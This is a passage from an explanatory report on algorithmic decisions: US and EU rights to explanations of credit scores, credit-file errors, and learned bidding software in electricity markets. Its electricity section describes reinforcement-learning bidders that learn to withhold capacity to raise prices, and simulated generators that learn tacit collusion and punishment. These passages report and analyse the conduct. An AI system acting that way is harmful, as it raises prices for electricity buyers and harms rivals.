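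Someone has to compare the groups to find this out. Under Regulation B's effects test, also known as disparate impact, a difference between groups did not decide a case by itself. The lender could defend a neutral rule by showing that the rule met a legitimate business need. The lender could still lose if another rule would have met that need with less effect on the disadvantaged group. If bank balances predicted default equally well, and using them instead meant refusing 180 Black and 150 white applicants, the lender would have had trouble defending its rule about addresses.

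The CFPB removed this test from Regulation B in a rule published on April 22, 2026 and effective July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that lenders still can't treat people differently because of race or another protected characteristic, or deliberately use a neutral factor as a stand-in for one. In the example, the applicants would have to show that the lender chose its address rule to disadvantage Black people. That will be especially hard if software found the pattern in old records and nobody chose it.

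The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of its three parts changes the duty to give reasons.

The change also does not reach every loan. Mortgage applicants may still be able to rely on the Fair Housing Act, and state lending laws may also allow claims based on effects. For a credit card or car loan, whether an applicant can bring such a claim now depends largely on the state they live in.

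Two non-profit groups and two companies sued to overturn the rule on May 27, 2026. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that Regulation B had recognised the effects test since 1977, and that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination. It also warns that a model trained on past lending can "bake in" past discrimination. The plaintiffs also challenge how the rule was made, including a 32-day comment period that ran over Thanksgiving.

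The CFPB mainly argues that the best reading of ECOA's text doesn't allow such claims. The plaintiffs reply that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in 1971 when it recognised the effects test in employment law. But the phrase comes from the Court's opinion in that case, so it is weak evidence of what Congress meant in a different statute. When the Court allowed similar claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on wording about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, and ECOA has no close equivalent. The Court also gave weight to Congress having amended that act without rejecting earlier rulings. The plaintiffs make the same argument about ECOA, and this history favours them, though the text seems to favour the CFPB.

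Both companies that sued earn money by testing lenders' models for discrimination, so they have a financial interest in the outcome of the case. They allege that lenders have already cut back on this testing because of the rule. If so, fewer lenders will know whether their models refuse one group more often than another. Applicants can't find this out themselves, since each sees only one decision. Even lenders often have to estimate race from names and addresses, because Regulation B generally forbids them to ask about it outside home lending.

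Testing also helps lenders find better models. FinRegLab and the Stanford researchers found that automated searches for less discriminatory models worked better than the older practice of removing suspect inputs, partly because other inputs often carry the same information. In November 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned about two suspect inputs, rent and employment records, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Lenders use rent records partly to approve people with little credit history, so banning the records could hurt some of the people the warning is meant to protect. A lender would do better to compare its decisions with and without them.

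Federal supervisors have been inconsistent about such comparisons. PYMNTS reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. But Cooley reports that the office has also removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations.

### How often credit files are wrong

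Applicants have the best chance of overturning a refusal when their credit file contains a mistake. For a study published in 2012, FTC researchers helped 1,001 people review their reports from the three national credit bureaus, and 26% found at least one error that might have affected their credit.

About four in five of those who disputed an error got at least one change to a report, which was 21% of everyone in the study. The credit score changed for 13% of participants, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, where they might have paid less for a loan. The figures are old, and people who check their reports without an expert's help may miss errors that these participants found.

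A dispute doesn't always settle the matter. In a follow-up published in 2015, the FTC went back to 121 people who had unresolved disputes, and nearly 70% still believed that some of the information was wrong, though they may not all have been right. More recent figures cover complaints sent through the CFPB rather than ordinary disputes. The three bureaus reported giving relief in fewer than 2% of the complaints the CFPB examined for 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019.

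An applicant who suspects an error can use the FCRA notice to identify the company that supplied the credit report, order the file and dispute the entry. The company normally has 30 days to investigate. Even if it corrects the file, the lender doesn't have to reopen the application, so the applicant may need to apply again.

The applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got its data. Suppose a lender refuses someone because of a late rent payment. If the record came from a consumer reporting company, the lender has to name that company, and the applicant can dispute the record with it. If the landlord gave the record directly to the lender, the applicant can ask the lender what kind of information it received, but there is no reporting company to investigate it. The main reason in the ECOA notice could be the same in both cases.

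### Human review in Colorado

Neither ECOA nor the FCRA gives a refused applicant the right to have a person reconsider the application. This matters most to people whose files are accurate but incomplete, such as the applicant from an earlier section who had a year without wages and now has a permanent job. The credit bureau has no error to correct, and the lender may ignore the employer's letter.

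PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado's Department of Law has adopted rules that spell out when a company can decline a consumer's request for human review. The rules define financial and lending services to include loan servicing and debt collection, so they also cover automated decisions about people who already have a loan.

How much this helps will depend on how often companies can decline and whether reviewers simply follow the score. The reviewer needs the file, the employer's letter and the authority to overrule the model and approve the loan. The state could check whether reviews are more than a formality by asking lenders how many refusals their reviewers reverse and how well those borrowers later repay.

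## What can a person in Europe demand to know about a score?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people in the European Union rights over automated decisions since 2018. The newer Consumer Credit Directive and AI Act add rights to an explanation. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have clarified what companies that score people for lenders must tell those people.

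Article 22 of the GDPR bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

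A company that makes automated decisions about people has to tell them so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". People can also ask for that information later, along with a copy of their own data, and the company normally has a month to reply. The right to information about the logic therefore depends largely on what counts as an automated decision and who makes it.

### When the score itself is the decision

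A bank refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but said the inputs and their weights were a trade secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

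If the courts had accepted that SCHUFA had decided nothing, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation, and the bank generally couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU prevented this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused people with low scores in almost all cases.

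The SCHUFA judgment doesn't specify how often a lender must follow a score before the lender counts as drawing strongly on it. Suppose 100 people with low scores apply to each of two banks. The first refuses 97. At the second, loan officers read every file and refuse 60. The first bank resembles the ones in the SCHUFA case, but the second could argue that its officers make the decisions. The European Central Bank's workshops found that people make most lending decisions with support from a model, so this argument could matter a great deal.

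Scores that lenders follow closely are unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. SCHUFA's best hope was a German statute on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court that referred the case doubted that the statute was enough, because it regulates the use of scores, not their calculation. The CJEU sent that question back to the Wiesbaden court, as the law firm Michalsons explains.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

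The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind its assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her anything more.

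Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This was of little use to her, because someone who knows that an agency gives equal weight to their age, sex and address still doesn't know which of them lowered the score. The explanation also didn't fit the refusal. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the score that the company gave CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment used for the phone contract rated her as not creditworthy.

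An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. CK won that case but still got no explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, although it had told her nothing new. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data used in the calculation
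- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

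### What the court required

The CJEU ruled on February 27, 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show them which of their data the company used and how. A company must provide this even if its calculations are complex. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough on its own, because most people couldn't use either to contest a decision.

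The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, but they didn't require one. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, the lender could tell the applicant with a missed payment and high debt that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment. The applicant wouldn't learn from this that high debt had also raised the score.

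The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation. The judges said Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the result used for the phone contract, including why that result differed from the better score it had sent CK. A lender that sends applicants a LIME approximation might not meet this requirement if the approximation doesn't match the lender's model near the applicant's case, though the judgment doesn't discuss such methods.

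Commentators differ on whether a company might ever have to reveal a model's internal numbers. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, concludes that the company must explain its algorithm but need not reveal all of it. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, argue that the right could in principle extend to the numbers a model has learned, if these help the person understand and contest the result. The two views are compatible, because a person could easily use the points on a scorecard but could rarely use the 1,666 numbers in the credit-card network described earlier.

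The CJEU didn't adopt the expert's list, and CK has no automatic right to other people's scores. She can check whether the data about her are correct, but she may need an authority or a court to check whether the explanation is true.

### How courts must weigh trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person can see. The person may get only part of the information, but the company can't use trade secrecy to justify telling them nothing.

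Bauer and colleagues write that the Austrian data protection authority can examine a credit agency's trade secrets privately, while in Germany people have to enforce their right to information in the civil courts, which have no such procedure. German judges can order confidentiality, but this protects the secrets only from outsiders, not from the person suing. A German agency therefore risks having to show that person its model, and applicants may receive less information because the agency fights harder to prevent this.

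A company can also refuse an abusive request for access. In March 2026 the CJEU ruled that this includes a request made solely to claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*. The ruling shouldn't stop someone from asking why a lender refused them.

### What changed in 2026

The EU's "digital omnibus" on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026. It amends the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR, so these rights are unchanged. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22, in a separate bill in November 2025.

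The omnibus may help expose discrimination, which explanations of single decisions often can't do. It lets more companies, including those that use a high-risk system they didn't build, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

The new Consumer Credit Directive helps applicants whose lender keeps a person involved. Member states must apply its rules from November 20, 2026. If a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the automated part. The applicant can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

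The directive would apply at the second bank in the earlier example, where officers read every file, but the GDPR's rules on automated decisions might not. The directive would also help the applicant who had a year without wages and now has a permanent job, because the lender would have to let them explain this and request a review. CK probably couldn't have used it, because a monthly phone contract isn't normally a loan.

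### Who can use Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. They must request these from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not from the company that built it. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

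*The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center for the Austrian social affairs ministry, concludes that the right also covers human decisions in which the system's output played more than a minor part. It recommends that companies explain the main reasons, how much each one counted, and whether a person could have corrected the result and did so. That last point would help an applicant find out whether a loan officer had simply followed the score. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't list these items, so courts may require less.

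The manual also states that people will probably be able to direct requests to a credit agency, because the agency uses the system to produce a score used in preparing the final decision. This follows the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, but the act contains no explicit provision to that effect.

| | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Decisions by software alone, and scores that lenders follow closely | Credit checks that involve automated processing | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems |
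| Who must answer | The company that makes the decision or score | The lender | The system's user |
| Explanation | The logic actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, including its logic and risks | The system's role and the decision's main elements |
| Right to human review | Yes | Yes | No |

Article 86 also doesn't apply to the extent that another EU law already gives the same right. It is unclear how this exception affects people who can use the GDPR, and the manual advises companies to answer under both laws if in doubt. A company can be fined for withholding information that the GDPR requires it to give, but there is no direct fine for breaking Article 86.

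### Credit is covered, but most diagnosis and bidding are not

Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the act. The list includes credit scoring of individuals but not software for detecting financial fraud. This gap is significant because the banks in the European Central Bank's workshops used neural networks mainly to detect fraud. A customer whose bank froze an account because of a fraud alert couldn't rely on Article 86, but might still use the GDPR if software alone made the decision.

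Most diagnostic software is also outside Article 86. A chest X-ray system is usually high-risk because it is a medical device, and the act deals with regulated products separately from the systems in Annex III. The annex does include some health-related systems, such as those used to price health insurance and to decide which emergency patients to treat first. Someone who pays more for health insurance because of a score may therefore have a right under Article 86 that a patient whose tumour the diagnostic software missed does not have.

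Patients can still use the GDPR to get a copy of their data. They could also try to extend the SCHUFA ruling by arguing that a diagnostic score is itself a decision if doctors almost always follow it. That argument would be hard to make for the software in the Swedish mammography trial, because the radiologists often disagreed with the software.

Article 86 excludes the part of Annex III on critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in electricity supply and similar systems. Bidding software probably isn't a safety component, because its purpose is to set prices and quantities, not to prevent accidents. Annex III doesn't list electricity trading elsewhere, so Article 86 wouldn't cover a bid even without the exclusion. Anyone questioning a bid would have to turn to the EU's energy-trading rules.

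### When Article 86 starts to apply

The omnibus postponed most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Article 113*, the amended timetable, sets the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring among the uses postponed to 2027.

The start date of Article 86 itself is less clear. The postponement covers the first three sections of the act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the act's general start date as August 2, 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a list of the amendments, includes no change to Article 86. On a literal reading, people have been able to ask for explanations since that date.

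A lender could argue that the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among the postponed sections, so no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, which already exists. The applicant's literal reading seems slightly better, but until a court decides, an applicant would do better to use the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system was used in a decision about them is also postponed, so many won't know there is anything to ask about.

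Some scoring systems may be exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the omnibus clarified a grace period for existing high-risk systems. In general, the act applies to a system in use before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. A private lender that kept an old model unchanged might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86.

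### What agencies and courts have done since the rulings

The Austrian data protection authority responded to the Dun & Bradstreet judgment within two weeks, in a circular to the trade association for financial services. It warned that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and that the answer must concern the individual's own case (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It also told companies that claim trade secrecy to expect to hand over the information for review, and said it could fine companies that break the rules.

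A regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, went further in 2025. According to Bauer and colleagues, it ordered a credit bureau to disclose how each piece of data entered the score, how much weight it had, and what the score would have been without it.

The two-mark applicant, who scored 40%, would learn from such an order that the score would have been 16% without the missed payment and 20% without the high debt. These differences of 24 and 20 points are exactly true of the model, but they aren't shares of the score. They add up to 44 points, while this applicant scored only 36 points more than someone with neither mark, because debt and a missed payment together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. The applicant can still see that, of the two changes, only removing the missed payment would have brought the score below the 18% cut-off.

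The method can fail when two entries contain the same information, as in the earlier example of a file that lists one missed payment twice. The report would then suggest that neither entry mattered. A bureau can avoid this by removing related entries as a group. For something like age, which everyone has, the bureau also has to choose a replacement value, and different values will give different answers.

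Bauer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that SCHUFA used only logistic regression and models made of many decision trees, gave consumers simplified explanations in an app, and disclosed full details only to data protection authorities. They interpret this as a way to avoid revealing more sophisticated models in court. If they are right, legal risk has influenced which models SCHUFA uses as well as what it tells people.

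### Whether an explanation helps someone contest a score

*Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) argues that the technology cannot deliver all that these rights promise. Methods such as SHAP and LIME only approximate how a complex model works, so their explanations may be wrong or create misplaced trust. Douglas concludes that these explanations are not reliable enough to identify or overturn unfair decisions, and that the law should allow fully automated decisions only if people can understand the model.

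This criticism is fair for LIME, but weaker for counterfactuals like those the CJEU suggested, which can be exactly true even when the model is opaque. Douglas is right that a counterfactual may not show whether the refusal was unfair. But a person can often contest a refusal with other evidence, and the GDPR helps them get some of it. They can see their data, correct errors, and tell a human reviewer about facts the model didn't use. European law gives less help to someone who suspects that an equally good model would have approved them, because none of these three rights clearly requires a lender to run other models.

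Douglas would also stop using automated predictions where the outcome depends on people's choices, and gives default on a car loan as an example. That would rule out automated scorecards as well as neural networks. Loan officers would still have to predict who will repay, and their reasoning can be harder to check than a scorecard.

Bauer and colleagues are more worried that lenders will choose convenient explanations. A lender could disclose only harmless counterfactuals, or pick a comparison group for SHAP that makes the influence of sex look small. In both cases the applicant would receive an accurate explanation but could not tell what the lender had left out.

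### A neutral body to explain scores

Bauer and colleagues propose an institution that would produce explanations in place of the lender. Scoring companies would confidentially give it their models, training data and documents. An applicant could ask it for a plain-language report on the main factors and some changes that would have altered the result. Regulators would receive reports on how the model treats different groups. The institution would also decide how much a company must disclose, because courts and data protection authorities often lack the technical knowledge to judge whether an explanation is good enough.

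The institution's greatest advantage would be that it could check an explanation against the model. CK could not do this when Dun & Bradstreet sent her a good score that didn't match the refusal. The institution would need the exact version of the model and a record of the data at the time, as would a hospital investigating a missed diagnosis.

The proposal has practical problems, and Bauer and colleagues acknowledge several of them. A public agency might be slow and short of experts. A private company paid by lenders would have a reason to please them, so it would need outside supervision. The lender would still have to provide its own explanation under the GDPR, and could face claims for damages if the two explanations differed. Collecting many companies' models and customer records in one place would also attract hackers.

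A smaller version that began with counterfactuals would avoid some of these difficulties. Counterfactuals can require only the applicant's file and a way to run the model, so the institution could answer many applicants without holding any training data, although it would need more data to test for discrimination. SHAP's comparison group often comes from past customers' personal data, and companies may have to show that the GDPR allows them to reuse it. A pilot could count how many applicants found an error and how many refusals lenders then reversed.

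### Gaming and copying

One reason for scoring companies to keep their methods secret is that people may change what the model measures without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose the two-mark applicant learns that high card debt raised the score, borrows from a relative to clear the card, and applies again. The card debt disappears from the record and the score falls from 40% to 20%, but the applicant owes as much as before. Bauer and colleagues add that people who understand finance will be better at this, so explanations could widen existing inequalities.

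Some inputs are harder to game than others. Nobody can undo a real missed payment, and someone who pays bills on time for a year to improve a score has probably become a better risk. A lender could make the trick with the card harder by using the average balance over several months. It could also explain the credit score but keep its fraud checks secret, since criminals have more to gain from learning how those checks work.

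The second concern is that competitors could copy a model by collecting explanations from many customers. This is most realistic for the simplest models. On a scorecard, a given fact adds the same number of points for everyone, so a competitor might reconstruct the whole card from a few hundred detailed reports like those ordered in Bayreuth. A model made of many trees would be much harder to copy, because the effect of each fact depends on the others. Strict disclosure could therefore give agencies less reason to use readable models, unless authorities protect the exact weights.

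A competitor that copied a scorecard would still lack the agency's records of how millions of people have paid their debts, which are probably worth more than the formula. An agency that fears copying can tell applicants which facts lowered their scores and which changes would have altered the decision, and give the exact weights only to the authority that checks whether the explanation is true.

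## How does a learned bidding system act, and what harm can it do?

A battery's bid can change the electricity price that its software forecasts, whereas a mammogram score doesn't change whether a woman has cancer. Mistakes by bidding software can lose its owner money. The software can also harm rivals and electricity buyers by using market power, manipulating the market, or keeping prices high alongside other companies' software.

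### How the auction sets a price

Suppose buyers need 100 MW for one hour. Generator A offers 60 MW at $30 per megawatt-hour, battery B offers 50 MW at $40, and gas plant C offers 40 MW at $120. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first, so it takes all of A's power and 40 MW of B's. The most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for all the power sold, which here is $40 per megawatt-hour. B receives $1,600 and buyers pay $4,000 in total.

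A small seller has little reason to ask for more than its costs, because it receives the common price anyway and may sell nothing if it asks too much. A seller large enough to affect the price may profit by asking for more.

An Australian battery has ten price bands for discharging and ten for charging, according to Eschenbaum's *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), and its owner can rebid to move power between them. Suppose B has bands at $40 and $300, and moves 20 MW from the first to the second. The operator now gets 60 MW from A and 30 MW from B, and has to buy the last 10 MW from C, so the price becomes $120. B sells less power but earns $3,600, and buyers pay $12,000.

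Economists call this withholding. B also keeps 10 MWh that it can sell later. Generator A does nothing, yet its revenue rises from $2,400 to $7,200, a larger gain than B's.

### How software chooses a bid

Fluence's bidding platform, Mosaic, uses thousands of variables to forecast prices and plans its bids up to a day ahead, according to AEMC staff.

A battery can sell each megawatt-hour only once, so the software has to estimate what stored energy will be worth later, as in the earlier choice between selling and waiting. Eschenbaum estimates this value by working backwards from the end of the day. In simplified form, the value of having charge *S* at time *t* is

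V_t(S) = max over S′ of [ profit now from moving to charge S′ + expected V_(t+1)(S′) ].

Selling now makes sense only if the price is at least roughly the value of keeping one more megawatt-hour of charge. B's high offer is therefore reasonable if B expects to sell the 20 MWh for $300 later in the evening, but it is withholding if B's aim is to bring in C.

A fixed rule, such as "discharge whenever the price is above $200", does only what its author wrote. A program trained by reinforcement learning observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. In *MARS-DA*, Chen, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained such a program to sell power from a simulated 100 MW gas plant. The state included the day-ahead price, recent price swings, forecast demand and whether the plant was running. The action was the share of capacity to sell a day ahead, with the rest sold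 at the real-time price. The reward was profit minus a penalty for risk.

Chen and colleagues trained the program on 2018–2021 data from PJM, a large US electricity market, and tested it on data from 2022 and from the year to September 2025. They report that it earned better risk-adjusted returns than four other methods, including one that didn't learn.

Two other recent experiments also report gains:

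- *Multi-market value-stacking* (2026) simulated a battery that sold both reserve capacity and real-time balancing energy. Varying the amount of reserve it offered produced a net profit of €3.06 million, compared with €2.84 million for the best strategy that always offered the same amount. The battery also went through more charging cycles, which add wear. The comparison is between two ways of offering reserve, so it doesn't show how much learning itself was worth.
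- Abate, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for intraday photovoltaic trading*, tested a program that adjusted solar farms' sales as forecasts improved during the day. From 2021 to 2024, it earned significantly more than selling only in the day-ahead market, in all four Danish and Swedish price zones they studied.

### How a program can learn to withhold

Suppose B's owner installs a program whose state is the level of demand, whose action is whether to move 20 MW to $300, and whose reward is B's revenue.

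| Demand | B's revenue with 50 MW at $40 | B's revenue with 20 MW moved to $300 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | $800 | $800 |
| 100 MW | $1,600 | $3,600 |
| 120 MW | $6,000 | $3,600 |

The program keeps an estimate of what each action earns in each state. After each attempt, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the actual result:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (revenue − old estimate).

If the program's estimate for withholding at 100 MW starts at $1,600, one attempt raises it to $1,800 and a second to $1,980, so the program chooses withholding more often at that level of demand. It also learns not to withhold at 120 MW, because the operator needs C anyway and B loses revenue by selling less. The code contains an instruction to maximise revenue but none to raise prices. Practical systems usually replace the table of estimates with a neural network and also count future revenue.

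A bidding program can learn to influence the market price only if its bids affect that price during training. Chen and colleagues' program traded at recorded prices, which its bids could not change. In *PowerZooJax* (2026), simulated generators set prices through their own bids. Together they made £6,900 a day when they all bid their true costs, £303,000 with a fixed, medium-sized markup, £395,000 when they learned to maximise profit, and £598,000 when they always bid the maximum.

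Existing contracts can remove the incentive to withhold. Suppose B has already agreed to sell 40 MWh at a fixed $40, and must pay the buyer the difference if the market price is higher. If B withholds, it earns $3,600 from the market but owes the buyer $3,200, so it keeps only $400, compared with $1,600 if it had bid normally. A regulator therefore also needs to know B's contracts to judge its motives. For the same reason, AEMC staff expect contracts to reduce the risk of collusion, but less so over time, because higher market prices raise the prices in new contracts.

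RenewEconomy reports that when Australian batteries set the price in the June quarter of 2025, it averaged $478, almost double the average from the year before. That doesn't prove that battery operators withheld power, because they tend to sell when power is scarce.

### Costly mistakes by the owner's own software

A badly designed reward can teach a program to do nothing. Abate and colleagues found this problem with a common reward for solar trading, which includes gains and losses from forecast errors that would have occurred whether or not the program traded. Suppose such errors cost a solar farm €5,000 one day and earn it €4,000 the next. These swings make it hard for the program to learn from a good trade that earns an extra €50. They solved this by subtracting what the farm would have earned without trading, so that doing nothing always scores zero.

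Chen and colleagues' published reward formula also looks wrong. If profit is in dollars, their settings give the highest reward for a profit of $2 an hour, and a profit of $1,000 scores far worse than zero. They may have misstated a setting or a unit, since they report good results. But an owner who copied the printed formula could end up with software that avoids large profits.

Training can also stall without anyone noticing. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids* (Xu, Jing and Pan, 2026) examines what happens when software corrects a network's output to fit market rules. Suppose the highest permitted price is $300 and the network outputs $350, which the software cuts to $300. If the network then outputs $340, the bid and the revenue don't change, so training gets no information about whether to raise or lower the output. Results level off, and the owner may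 conclude that the network has finished learning.

Even simple pricing rules can produce absurd prices when they interact. In 2011, one Amazon seller set the price of a textbook at 1.27 times a competitor's, while another charged 0.9983 times the lowest competing price. The price reached $23 million. Each round of repricing raised it by about 27%, so a book that started at $100 would reach that price in about 52 rounds. This was probably a mistake, since neither seller could expect to sell a textbook for $23 million, although AEMC staff present it as algorithmic collusion.

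Few individual failures in battery software are publicly documented, so it is hard to know how often they happen. Eschenbaum's figures give a rough idea of how much more batteries could have earned. In a random sample from before July 2025, a different energy bid would have earned over $1,000 more in 10.8% of cases. That share fell to 0.3% after the market operator began publishing more information about how much energy batteries held. Some of these apparent losses may come from errors in Eschenbaum's estimate of what the stored energy was worth.

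A trader could catch some mistakes before they became expensive. But AEMC staff had heard anecdotally that some companies with automated bidding have no trader on duty overnight, although market rules require someone to be available.

### How bots flooded a Spanish order queue

A trader manipulates a market by sending misleading signals or disrupting it, rather than by simply asking a high price. Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, fined three companies in 2024 for using bots to do this. *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a Axpo Iberia S.L* (2024) describes the scheme in detail.

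Trading in the next day's electricity opened at 15:10. New capacity to export power to France often became available at about 22:00, and French buyers paid much more than Spanish and Portuguese ones. The exchange matched the earliest sell orders first, so a company whose orders arrived first at 15:10 could get the best French prices that night.

Companies therefore raced to be first. In October 2022, the exchange set a minimum time between messages and began rejecting any that arrived too soon, but rejected messages still took up space in the processing queue. According to the CNMC, Axpo exploited this by sending messages it knew were invalid, which blocked competitors' orders until trading opened and one of Axpo's valid orders could enter near the front. From October 10, the exchange rejected 98.2% of Axpo's messages for arriving too soon. In December, it received more than 20,000 submissions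 in five minutes, and only one was valid.

Axpo denied manipulation, arguing that it had broken the timing rule on only two days, in response to competitors doing the same, and that the exchange's clock had wrongly flagged some messages. The CNMC rejected this defence. ACER's *REMIT breaches* (2024), a notice from the EU agency for energy regulators, reports fines of €1.5 million for Axpo and €6 million for Gesternova. CNMC (2024) reports a fine of €1,081,502 for the third company, Neuro Energía. All three decisions were subject to appeal, according to ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026).

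Nothing in the Axpo decision suggests that its bots learned to flood the queue with messages. They could have followed a simple instruction to send messages as fast as possible. The regulator could prove what happened from message logs without explaining any model. In March 2023, new rules put the best-priced orders first, which removed the reward for flooding the queue. Automated trading has continued to grow. It rose from 44% of the volume on EPEX, a large European power exchange, in 2020 to 70% in 2024, according to figures cited by ACER.

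### Whether algorithms can learn to collude

Companies can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. Staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) argued in July 2024 that Australia's electricity market was increasingly vulnerable to it, in a paper that became public only in September 2025, according to WattClarity's *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’* (2025).

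The staff gave several reasons. Electricity is the same whoever generates it, buyers can't easily use less when prices rise, and the ten largest companies generated nearly 80% of it in 2023. Since 2021, companies have competed 288 times a day instead of 48. They also receive forecasts every five minutes that help them see how a rebid affects their rivals. If every company moved a small amount of power to a higher price band, all could gain at little risk.

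The paper's evidence came from other markets, such as German petrol stations, where margins rose by an average of 9% after stations adopted pricing algorithms, and by 29% where only two stations competed. Electricity bidding may work differently. Fluence says its technology is fundamentally different from the pricing algorithms in the paper. Declan Kelly, writing in the newsletter *Currently Speaking*, argues that batteries have different owners, contracts and goals, and that any owner could profit by breaking away from a group that kept prices high. Fluence and Kelly are both part of the industry and may have an interest in avoiding regulation.

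In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated an electricity market with four learning generators in 18 settings. In three settings that looked suspicious, they forced one generator to pursue immediate profit and watched how the others responded. In two of the three, the others lowered their bids, which hurt the first generator, and later raised them again. This punishment disappeared when the researchers trained generators with almost no memory and little concern for future profit.

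There was no punishment in the third setting, so ordinary market power was the more likely cause of the high prices there. Market power also explains part of the result in the other two settings, because bids mostly stayed high even when the bidders had no memory or foresight.

Several of the simulation's assumptions may favour collusion. Demand, costs and the network never changed within a setting. During training, part of each program could use information about the whole market, which competing companies wouldn't normally share. The generators also trained for 100,000 rounds, or 347 days of five-minute auctions, and bid at random for the first two weeks of that time. A sensible company wouldn't bid at random with real money, though it could train its software in a simulator first. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou say their results are not conclusive.

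Xu, Jing and Pan point out that most researchers stop such simulations when the generators' profits level off, without checking whether any generator could earn more by changing its own bid. If none can, the market is in a Nash equilibrium. They test for this by holding all but one generator's strategy fixed and training that generator to earn more. In their own simulation, no generator could gain more than about 1.3%.

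If a generator could gain a lot by changing its bid, it might never have discovered the better bid, or it might have avoided it because rivals would retaliate. High prices in a simulation are therefore weak evidence of collusion unless researchers also test for retaliation, as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did.

### When rivals use the same software

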